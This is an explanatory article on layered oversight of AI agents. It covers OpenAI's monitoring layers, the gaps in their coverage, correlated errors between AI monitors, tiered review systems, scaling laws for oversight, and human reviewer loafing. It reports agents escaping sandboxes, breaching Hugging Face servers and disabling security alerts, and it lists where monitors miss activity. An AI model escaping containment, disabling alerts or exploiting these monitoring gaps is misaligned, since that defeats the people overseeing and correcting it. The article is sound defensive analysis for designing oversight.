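# Layered human oversight of AI monitoring: how supervision chains fail and how to build escalation routes that work

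## What a supervision chain for AI consists of

In layered oversight of AI, programs watch an AI system, people watch the programs, and other people above them have the power to step in. Hospitals, space agencies and courts have long supervised work in layers. AI developers began doing so recently, mainly because of the volume of work to check. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by running code or operating other software, can work for hours with no person present, and a large developer runs so many agents at once that it couldn't hire enough people to read everything they do. Developers therefore have other AI models read the agents' work first and send people only what looks wrong. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls these monitoring models, which developers often build from their own internal models, the main oversight of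 agents at work inside AI companies.

The people in a supervision chain answer for what an AI system does, but most of what they know about it comes from another AI system, often through a colleague. Whether they can still control the first system depends on how the steps between them and it fit together.

### Parts and terms

A *monitor* is a program, often itself an AI model, that examines what an AI system does and flags what looks wrong. An *overseer* is a person whose task is to check an AI system, a monitor or another overseer, and to act on what they find. Monitors or overseers with the same task form a *layer*. The *supervision chain* is the sequence of layers from the AI system up to the *top overseer*, the person or body that can stop the system or overrule everyone below. A sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which developers run agents, is a safeguard but not a layer,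 because it limits what an agent can reach without checking what the agent does.

Cases move through the chain by *escalation*, in which one layer passes a case to a higher one because it cannot or should not decide the case itself. An *appeal* is a request by a person affected by a decision that someone else review it. For example, if a monitor flags a customer's account and the employee on duty is unsure whether to suspend it, the employee can escalate the case to the head of safety. If the company then suspends the account, the customer can appeal by asking for another person to review the decision. The difference matters because escalation depends on somebody inside the chain having doubts. A confident mistake never gets escalated, and the person affected may be the only one who knows it is a mistake.

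### Three jobs a layer can have

"Adding a layer" can mean quite different things, and a designer should settle which one is intended before adding anything.

A layer can re-examine behaviour that the layer below has already reviewed, as a second doctor reads the same X-ray. It needs the original evidence, not just the lower layer's summary, and it helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the lower layer's.

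A layer can also audit the layer below, checking whether it does its work at all: whether the monitor is running, whether all the traffic reaches it, and whether the employee on duty opens the alerts. An auditor has to see the cases that the layer below let through, because they include the ones it should have caught.

Or a layer can decide cases passed up to it. That takes authority and enough time to use it.

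One layer may do more than one of these jobs, but doing one well does not ensure that the others are done. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in July and August 2026. They found that about 10% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that monitors should have read between May and July may have gone unread. The monitoring system did not review the moments at which an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. Unread traffic produces no alerts, so even a manager who judged every alert correctly would not have learned of the gap from them.

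### OpenAI's chain, step by step

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes such a chain layer by layer. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the company expects of a model, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or gaming an evaluation. OpenAI widened the system after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, come before the human response. The early layers use little computing power and the later ones more. OpenAI's August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), estimated the system's total computing use at roughly 20% of that of the monitored models.

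Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing text) and flag patterns that go with concerning behaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI set the probes to catch as many possible risks as they can, accepting false alarms, and it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. Diario TI reports that OpenAI takes this sample because it is still working out whether the probes detect kinds of misalignment that nobody has seen before. The sample works as an audit, since any trouble the next layer finds in it is trouble the probes missed. It does little to stop any particular bad session, because it leaves out about 19 in 20 of those that the probes miss.

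Layer 1 is an AI reviewer. It reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), with the same context the agent had when it acted. For Codex and for frontier reinforcement learning (training the most advanced models by trial and reward), the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for both. This would close a gap that METR and Redwood found in the older version, where the monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could put off its review indefinitely.

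If the reviewer flags something, Layer 2, an investigating agent, takes over. It can read the available transcripts of the watched agent's whole history, look up what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment. Knowing the purpose helps a good deal because an attempted break-in means something different in a hacking test than in a bookkeeping task. OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may need immediate intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying, even when there is no immediate danger.

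Layer 3 compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation: network logs, system telemetry (measurements computers record about their own operation) and earlier incidents. For example, an agent's written reasoning may leave out an internet connection that appears in a network log. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person, while alignment reviewers look for patterns in reports across cases.

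People first enter the chain at this stage. When paging is on, high-priority security alerts typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, NDTV Profit reports. These *on-call responders*, the people on duty who receive alerts first, can review the evidence, inspect the affected systems and contain the incident. Some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. A central stop system, the Control Room, can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. In August OpenAI described a rule that the teams should pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. Someone has to be available to apply that rule. By October, the company was working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if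 nobody had dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, Diario TI reports.

The whole chain runs alongside the agent's work without blocking it, so responders usually learn of an act after the agent has taken it. OpenAI has two reasons for this. First, training does not have to wait for every investigation. Second, the company leaves a training sample's reward unchanged when the sample trips a monitor, because a model that loses reward for revealing misconduct in its reasoning may learn to hide the misconduct.

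### Which workloads skip a layer

Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip Layer 0, which NDTV Profit attributes to the sensitivity of the probes. They get more scrutiny as a result, because all of their activity goes straight to the more expensive reviewer. Layer 3, which checks against outside records, covers only sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. For other workloads, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly, without that check.

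Coverage also depends on the model. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers all internal Codex traffic, as well as every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September 2026. It covers most workloads for models that OpenAI rates above the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

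The human step has the largest gaps. According to Diario TI, only frontier training can page a responder at any hour, because of false alarms. Other traffic produces pages only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. A Codex session can therefore pass through three automated layers, each more expensive to run than the last, and produce a finding that pages no one, though somebody may still read it later. The chain is even shorter for outside customers' use of the most capable models. The system can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers.

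### The bodies above the responders

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, places two bodies higher in the chain. At each stage of development, the company judges whether its protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. These determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board of directors. The committee is the closest thing to a top overseer in OpenAI's account, but "may" leaves open how often either body is involved. The determinations also concern whether a model is safe enough to move to the next stage, which is a slower decision than whether to stop a particular agent. The passage does not describe how a single alert would get from the responder to the committee.

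All of this comes from OpenAI itself, so the evidence that the chain works is thin. OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident through its current monitors and reported that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the real breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no outsider has published a validation of that replay, and OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates. METR and Redwood tested the version in use until 21 July, before the expansion. The best evidence is probably a live case from September, when a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing three minutes later. However, this is a single success on the workload with the best paging, and it was also reported by OpenAI.

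Other developers have similar supervision chains with different weak spots. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares three developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviews transcripts after the fact, using monitors weaker than the models they check. It samples only 0.2% of some traffic, and METR found its human review running days behind. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran a prototype monitor over about a million coding-agent tasks and concluded that most flagged events came from the agent's misunderstandings or excessive zeal, without hostile intent.

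### An invented example

Developers publish so few rates that we use a made-up chain to show how layers combine. None of its figures is an estimate of any real system. In this example, a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are seriously harmful. An AI reviewer reads every session, an AI investigator investigates those the reviewer flags, an on-call responder handles those the investigator keeps, and a head of safety decides the cases the responder escalates.

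| Layer | Share of harmful sessions passed on | Share of harmless sessions passed on | Harmful sessions left, per day | False alarms left, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | 90% | 0.5% | 9 | about 5,000 |
| AI investigator | 90% | 2% | 8.1 | about 100 |
| On-call responder | 80% | 5% | 6.5 | about 5 |
| Head of safety | acts on 90% | not set | 5.8 | not set |

Multiplying the rates for harmful sessions gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58, so the company acts on 5.8 of the 10. More than four harmful sessions a day still get through, even though no layer's rate is below 80%. In return, the layers reduce the workload to one that people can handle. About one in 560 of the alerts that reach the reviewer is real, compared with one in 13 for the investigator and more than half of the cases that reach the head of safety.

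The three upper layers can lose harmful sessions but can't recover any missed below, because each receives only what the layer below sends. The one session a day that the reviewer misses stays undetected unless somebody checks unflagged traffic. Rereading a random 5% of that traffic would add almost 50,000 sessions to review each day and, even with perfect rereading, would find one missed case about every 20 days. This is enough to estimate the reviewer's miss rate over a long period, but it's a poor way to stop harm.

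The arithmetic also assumes that each layer's rate stays the same regardless of what the layers below pass on. This assumption is convenient but probably too optimistic, because a session that nearly fools the reviewer may well fool the investigator.

### Where such a chain can break

- No monitor covers the activity. The July incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running.
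- The monitor reads the session and misses the harm, and the next monitor misses it for the same reason.
- The watched agent interferes with the monitoring, perhaps without meaning to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages.
- A responder waves a real alert through, out of fatigue or because other people have checked it or will.
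- Each layer believes that another one was supposed to act.
- The alert arrives when paging is off, or stops with someone who doesn't pass it on.
- Nobody can reach the person with the power to stop the system.
- An employee sees the problem, but the only way to report it leads through the supervisor who caused it.
- The chain acts against the wrong person, who has no one to ask for a second look.
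- Nobody has tested the chain, so all of the above stays hidden until an incident.

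## Setting AI monitors to check other AI monitors

A developer can run a second monitor to catch what the first misses. How much this helps depends on whether the second monitor checks the sessions the first let through, and on how often the two make the same mistakes.

### The chance that both monitors miss

Suppose monitors A and B each read every session, and an alert from either is enough to catch a harmful one. A harmful session gets through only if both miss it. Let *m* be the share of harmful sessions that each monitor misses. If their errors are independent, B is as likely to miss a harmful session that A missed as any other harmful session, so the chance that both miss is *m*². If *m* is 10%, that chance is 1%.

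Errors are rarely independent, because a session that is hard for one monitor tends to be hard for another. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, *r*. For two monitors with the same miss rate,

*r* = (chance that both miss − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

The top of the fraction is the amount by which joint misses exceed what chance would produce. The bottom scales it so that *r* is 0 for independent monitors and 1 for monitors that miss exactly the same sessions. Rearranging gives

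chance that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 10% and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Adding B cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, not to 1%, so B misses 55% of the sessions that A misses.

A much weaker monitor B could do just as well if its misses were independent of A's. If it missed 55% of all harmful sessions, the joint miss rate would again be 5.5%. So a designer who compares candidates only by their individual miss rates can easily pick the wrong one.

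Letting either monitor raise an alert also adds false alarms. In the hypothetical company from the previous section, the AI reviewer wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions, about 5,000 a day. An independent second reviewer with the same rate would bring the total to almost 10,000 a day.

In many chains, B reads only what A has flagged, as OpenAI's investigating agent does. B then can't catch anything A missed, so its use is to remove false alarms. It removes fewer of them when its errors are correlated with A's. The same formula, with the false-alarm rate in place of *m*, gives the share of harmless sessions that both monitors flag. If each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and their errors are independent, both would flag about 25 of a million harmless sessions. With *r* = 0.5, both would flag about 2,500.

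### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the larger set of models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the larger set and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for other characteristics. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

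These percentages leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, so they are not values of *r*. They still show why an AI checker might approve a bad answer. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model grade others without an answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the grader's own developer. A monitor built on a model from the same developer as the agent it watches may therefore share blind spots with that agent as well as with other monitors.

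*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reached a similar result with a stricter measure of similarity. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions because both are right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of that accuracy from the observed agreement, then divides by the most by which agreement could exceed that expected level. It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

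In the experiment, nine models judged other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions, again without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. These data are correlational and come from multiple-choice tests, so they don't establish what causes the convergence.

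Three papers from 2026 report *r* directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* covers nine models labelling about 1,000 items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tests ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on choosing the better of two answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* combines answers from 15 frontier models (the most capable available) to two sets of benchmark questions, one mixed and one harder. The table shows the formula's results for the papers' average correlations.

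| Pair of models | Average *r* | Chance that both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (for comparison) | 0 | 1.0% |
| Two open-weight (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.206 | 2.9% |
| Two of 15 frontier models, harder questions (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) | 0.382 | 4.4% |
| Two of nine judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.391 | 4.5% |
| Two of 15 frontier models, mixed questions (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) | 0.464 | 5.2% |

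The last column is only an illustration, because it assumes that every model errs 10% of the time, and they did not all do so. None of the models was looking for misconduct in an agent's session, where correlations could be higher or lower. Correlations also varied widely around the average. Among the nine judges, *r* ranged from 0.161 for the least similar pair to 0.603 for the most similar, which would put the joint miss rate between 2.4% and 6.4% under the same assumption.

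Human checkers also share mistakes, though perhaps fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, the human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the gap is at best weak evidence that humans share fewer mistakes.

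### Adding a third monitor, or a tenth

Each further monitor adds less. If *n* judges' errors all correlate by *r*, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that their combined vote is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

For the nine judges at *r* = 0.391, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges, and for the ten open-weight judges at 0.206, about 3.5. Both figures are in line with what the two papers report. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third in a pool of 13 judges. By this rule, a panel of such judges is equivalent to at most about two independent judges on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third.

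Pairwise correlations can also make a large panel look safer than it is. The 15 frontier models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, while a standard statistical model fitted to their average correlation predicted 0.11%. The gap remained when the panel was limited to one model per provider. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. About half of those shared errors came from overuse of the label "contradiction". Part of the excess may come from faulty answer keys, which would also make every model appear wrong at once. Still, a designer with more than two monitors should count the cases that all of them miss, since pairwise figures don't reliably predict that number.

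### Tiered Agentic Oversight

The reviewers in the panels above have equal rank and vote. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system, TAO, that arranges AI reviewers in ranks, modelled on a hospital. TAO checks medical cases and requests for safety risks. One AI agent decides which specialties a case needs, and another assigns reviewers from those specialties to tiers. Tier 1 has up to three reviewers for initial screening, tier 2 has up to two for specialised review, and tier 3 has one for complex or critical cases. The reviewers are general-purpose language models with different instructions, for example to act as a pharmacist or an ethicist.

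Each reviewer reports a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and whether to escalate. A tier proposes escalation if any one reviewer votes for it or if the reviewers jointly decide on it after discussion. The tier above can accept the case or send it back with feedback. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the cases that tier 1 proposed, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those that tier 2 proposed. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the decision.

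The right to reject spares the upper tiers needless work, but a mistaken rejection can overrule the only reviewer that noticed a problem. TAO also fixes the team at the start, so it can't add a specialist later if the case turns out to need one. If the next tier is empty, the case goes no higher.

TAO did somewhat better than the alternatives. When run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it responded appropriately to 64.6% of a set of difficult medical prompts, compared with 60.6% for the next-best method. On medical triage it scored 62.0%, compared with 57.1%. On a third test its lead was 0.7 points, well within the variation between runs. In a cost comparison using a smaller Gemini model, TAO cost about six times as much per case as asking one model once, and took about five times as long.

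Removing any tier lowered the score on MedSafetyBench. The score fell most without tier 1 and least without tier 3, which Kim, Jeong and colleagues take as evidence that the initial filter matters most. But removing tier 1 took away three reviewers and removing tier 3 only one, which weakens the comparison. The paper is also inconsistent about the score, describing it as a measure of harmfulness, where lower is safer, but treating higher scores as better in its results.

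The effect of model order is probably the more useful finding. Placing the strongest models in tier 1 and weaker ones above them worked nearly as well as using the strongest in every tier, while the reverse order did worse. This makes sense if later tiers see only what earlier ones escalate. It suggests a weakness in chains like OpenAI's, which start with the cheapest layer, though a company that checks all of its agents' traffic may not be able to afford a more expensive first tier.

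On triage, TAO's accuracy rose from about 57% with one reviewer to 68.6% with six, then fell slightly. Simple majority voting levelled off at around 62.8% after three or four reviewers, roughly as the formula for correlated judges predicts. The TAO figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because each comes from the best arrangement found for that number of reviewers.

TAO could also ask for a clinician, and it did so in cases where its final reviewer was more confident. TAO had rated most of the cases with confidence above about 0.90 as high or critical risk, so the stakes seem to have prompted the request rather than doubt. This partly fixes a weakness of escalation, which is that a confident mistake never moves up. It doesn't help when the reviewers confidently rate a dangerous case as low risk.

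In a trial with six doctors and 20 triage scenarios, the doctors' feedback raised TAO's correct answers from eight (40%) to 12 (60%) without turning any correct answer into a wrong one. The doctors alone averaged 51.8%. They agreed moderately on whether human review had been necessary (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on how well TAO had handled the safety risks. Twenty scenarios are too few to say much about how often a clinician's input would help in practice.

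### Chains in which each monitor vouches for a stronger one

TAO's tiers all examine the same case. Researchers have proposed another kind of chain for when AI systems become more capable than any checker people trust. A trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one. If that model passes, it becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one, and so on up to the system people want to use. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would work in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

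They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" that wants to get past it. From the results they gave every model an Elo rating in each role, the kind of rating used in chess. If *G* is the Guard's rating in a game and *H* the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when the Houdini is rated 400 points higher. The researchers then related these game ratings to general ability, measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. In their account, ability makes no difference below the minimum needed to play. Above that minimum, the game rating rises roughly in a straight line with ability until the model plays as well as the game allows. The slopes of the lines for the two roles determine whether using stronger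 models gives the advantage to the Guard or the Houdini.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success when the target is 400 points stronger overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden Mafia player | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdinis improve faster | 10.0% |
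| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

The percentages assume the best number of steps for each game. Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, the target beats the whole chain in more than 85% of cases. Oversight success rates generally fall further as the target gets stronger.

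Every step has to succeed, so the steps' success rates multiply. If one Guard wrongly approves a model, that model becomes the next Guard, and its approval of anything stronger can't be relied on. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To reach 90% overall, each of the five would need to succeed about 98% of the time. Each extra step adds another chance of failure, unlike an extra monitor reading the same session, which can only improve detection because the miss rates multiply.

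Extra steps can still help, because each one crosses a smaller gap. In an invented game, a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and every point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. The target is 800 points stronger than the first Guard. In a single step, the Houdini is 400 points ahead and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each game is even, so the Guard wins both 25% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, the Guard wins each game about 76% of the time and all four 33% of the time. Five steps do slightly worse than four. Without the Guard's initial advantage, one step would be best, with about a 1% chance of success. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern more generally, with extra steps helping when the game favours the Guard at equal ability but not when it favours the Houdini.

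These figures are calculated from single-step games, and the researchers didn't run a whole chain. Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the steps are independent. If failures tend to occur together, the chain does better than the product suggests. For example, two 90% steps with *r* = 0.5 both succeed 85.5% of the time, not 81%. The researchers say that dependence between steps could help or hurt. Their Houdinis were also ordinary models told to play the part, in games much simpler than real supervision. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the warning that each step in a chain of approvals must be very reliable. The warning already applies in a small way, since Anthropic's monitors are weaker than the models they check.

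### Choosing how the second monitor should differ

A developer can estimate *r* by giving both monitors the same set of sessions known to be harmful. If each misses 20 of 200 and their misses are independent, about two sessions should be missed by both. Eleven joint misses would mean that *r* is 0.5. The estimate is rough with so few joint misses, but it is better than assuming independence. The developer can also use this test to compare the main ways of making the second monitor different from the first.

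A different developer's model may be less likely to share the first monitor's errors, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found extra agreement between models from the same company. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, although a group of other models in the same comparison correlated at 0.90 on average. However, more capable models tend to make more similar errors, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that joint failures stayed more frequent than predicted even with one model per provider. Different brand names don't reliably indicate independence either. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them.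 A practical drawback is that using a rival's model usually means sending it transcripts of internal work.

An open-weight model avoids that objection because a developer can run it on its own computers. It may be less capable but can still be useful. Suppose a frontier monitor misses 10% of harmful sessions and an open-weight one misses 30%. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, about 4.4% of harmful sessions would get past both. For two frontier monitors that each miss 10%, the figure would be 5.2% if their errors had the correlation of 0.464 measured on benchmark questions. Pairing the frontier monitor with the weaker model would then be better, provided that the weaker model's false alarms were manageable. However, the 0.1 is an assumption, and the advantage disappears if the true correlation is above about 0.16.

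*Different evidence.* Two monitors that read the same transcript will both miss anything the transcript leaves out, however different the models are. The strongest argument for this choice is that network logs or a probe of the agent's activations can reveal what the transcript doesn't. It also takes the most work to build, because someone has to collect the records, match them to the right session and work out what normal activity looks like in them. OpenAI makes its check against outside records only for sensitive workloads. The studies above compare models that had the same material, so they don't measure how far *r* falls when the evidence differs.

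Two monitors can be given different questions. One might look for actions the user didn't authorise, while another checks whether the agent's final report matches what it did. The same model can do both, which keeps costs down. TAO offers mild support for this approach, since its reviewers differ mainly in their instructions and together did better than a single model playing all the roles in turn. But rewording the same question is not enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the prompt style did not remove shared errors, nor did changing the model family or the random seed used in training. If the questions do differ in substance, each monitor covers harms that the other was not asked about. For example, if an agent deletes files without permission and reports it truthfully, the monitor checking the report has nothing to flag, so catching the deletion still depends on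 a single monitor.

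## Adding human reviewers to the chain

The formula for joint misses applies to human reviewers too, but a person's miss rate can change when a colleague is added. Someone who knows another person will look at the same case may look less carefully, or not at all. In experiments, two reviewers have sometimes caught far more than one person alone and sometimes no more. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers arranged the work, which a designer can also control.

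### When several people could act

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. The classic demonstration is Darley and Latané's (1968) *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. New York University students, each alone in a room, joined what they believed was a group discussion over an intercom, but the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he seemed to have one and begged for help. The students could not find out what anyone else was doing about it.

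| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported the seizure before the voice went silent | Average time to respond | Victim's chance of help from someone by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one of *n* listeners helps, 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is the share of students in that condition who helped. By the time the voice went silent, a victim with five listeners was no better off than a victim with one. At 45 seconds he was worse off, with no chance of help by Darley and Latané's calculation, compared with about 50% for a victim with one listener.

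Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so indifference does not explain their inaction. Students in the larger groups said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, although on average they clearly had. Darley and Latané suggested that the students shared the responsibility, shared any blame for doing nothing, and could assume that somebody else was already helping. Sending an alert to a shared channel, where nobody can see who has taken it, makes all three more likely.

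Real emergencies often turn out better. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2020), studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of the conflicts, at least one bystander tried to calm the situation or help the victim, and each additional bystander raised the odds of someone doing so by about 10%. This contradicts the seizure experiment less than it seems to, because most individuals still did nothing. On average, about 16 people were present and fewer than four stepped in.

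Some bystanders in the footage may also have been friends of the people fighting, since the researchers counted everyone else present as a bystander. The bystanders could see each other, and a street fight is hard to overlook. A reviewer of AI transcripts has to notice the problem first, and usually can't tell whether a colleague has read the case or only opened it. The footage is therefore more reassuring about obvious emergencies than about routine checking.

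### Two people watching the same automation

The main worry in routine checking is *social loafing*, putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant control room. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some participants did this alone, while others learned that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

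Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner only 85. Pairs covered 125, counting a diagnosis if either partner had checked it. Two people who each worked as hard as those working alone, and chose independently which diagnoses to check, would have covered about 137, so the pairs lost roughly half of the expected gain to loafing. Their remaining lead over a single person was not statistically significant, although an experiment this small could easily miss a real gain of that size. More worryingly, the lead nearly vanished after the first eight minutes or so, as people working alone began to check more and people with partners began to check less.

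The automation never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured effort but not errors caught. Cymek measured both in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. Participants who worked with a partner but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had reported a similar benefit from expected feedback in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013).

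A 25% loss can cancel a second person's contribution entirely, but only if one person alone would find most of the failures. The table assumes the two people's misses are independent.

| Found by one person alone | Found by two who work as hard as they would alone | Found by two who each find a quarter less |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 51% |
| 70% | 91% | 77% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |

The break-even point is about 89%. In the control-room task, one diligent person could check nearly everything, which may partly explain why pairs gained so little. A lone reviewer probably misses a lot in long, complicated agent transcripts, so a second one should help there even with some loafing.

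Pairs can also fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when it is wrong. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a false instruction, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) tested whether two-person crews resist it better than individuals. According to Cymek and colleagues, the crews made no fewer errors of either kind, and a 2001 study by Mosier and others likewise found no obvious advantage for teams. Skitka's group did not measure how much each crew member checked, so the members may have loafed, or both may have trusted the same machine and made the same mistake. The remedies are different, because individual feedback should reduce loafing but would not necessarily stop two diligent people from believing the same false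 reading.

### Reviewing what someone else has already reviewed

In an AI supervision chain, people usually work one after another, and the second often sees what the first decided. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, compared this with *blinded* review, in which the second person does not see what the first one found. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which was hidden in visual noise and easy to confuse with an F. Only one image in ten contained an E. A coloured frame prompted participants to move on after about nine seconds per image.

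The blinded experiment had 60 participants and the nonblinded one 57. In each, some worked alone, some believed they were the first of two reviewers, and some believed they were the second. In the nonblinded version, second reviewers saw marks supposedly made by a colleague but actually generated by a script. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images. In the last quarter the script marked nothing, leaving nine targets for the second reviewers to catch.

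| | Alone | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Nonblinded: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Nonblinded: seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Nonblinded: false alarms over the whole task | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

With blinding, Cymek found no loafing in either position. The pairs found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people who each found 40%. The individual rates also imply a correlation of about 0.07 between the two reviewers' misses, much lower than the typical values for language models in the previous section. Searching for letters is very different from answering benchmark questions, but the result suggests that two people who look separately can be close to independent.

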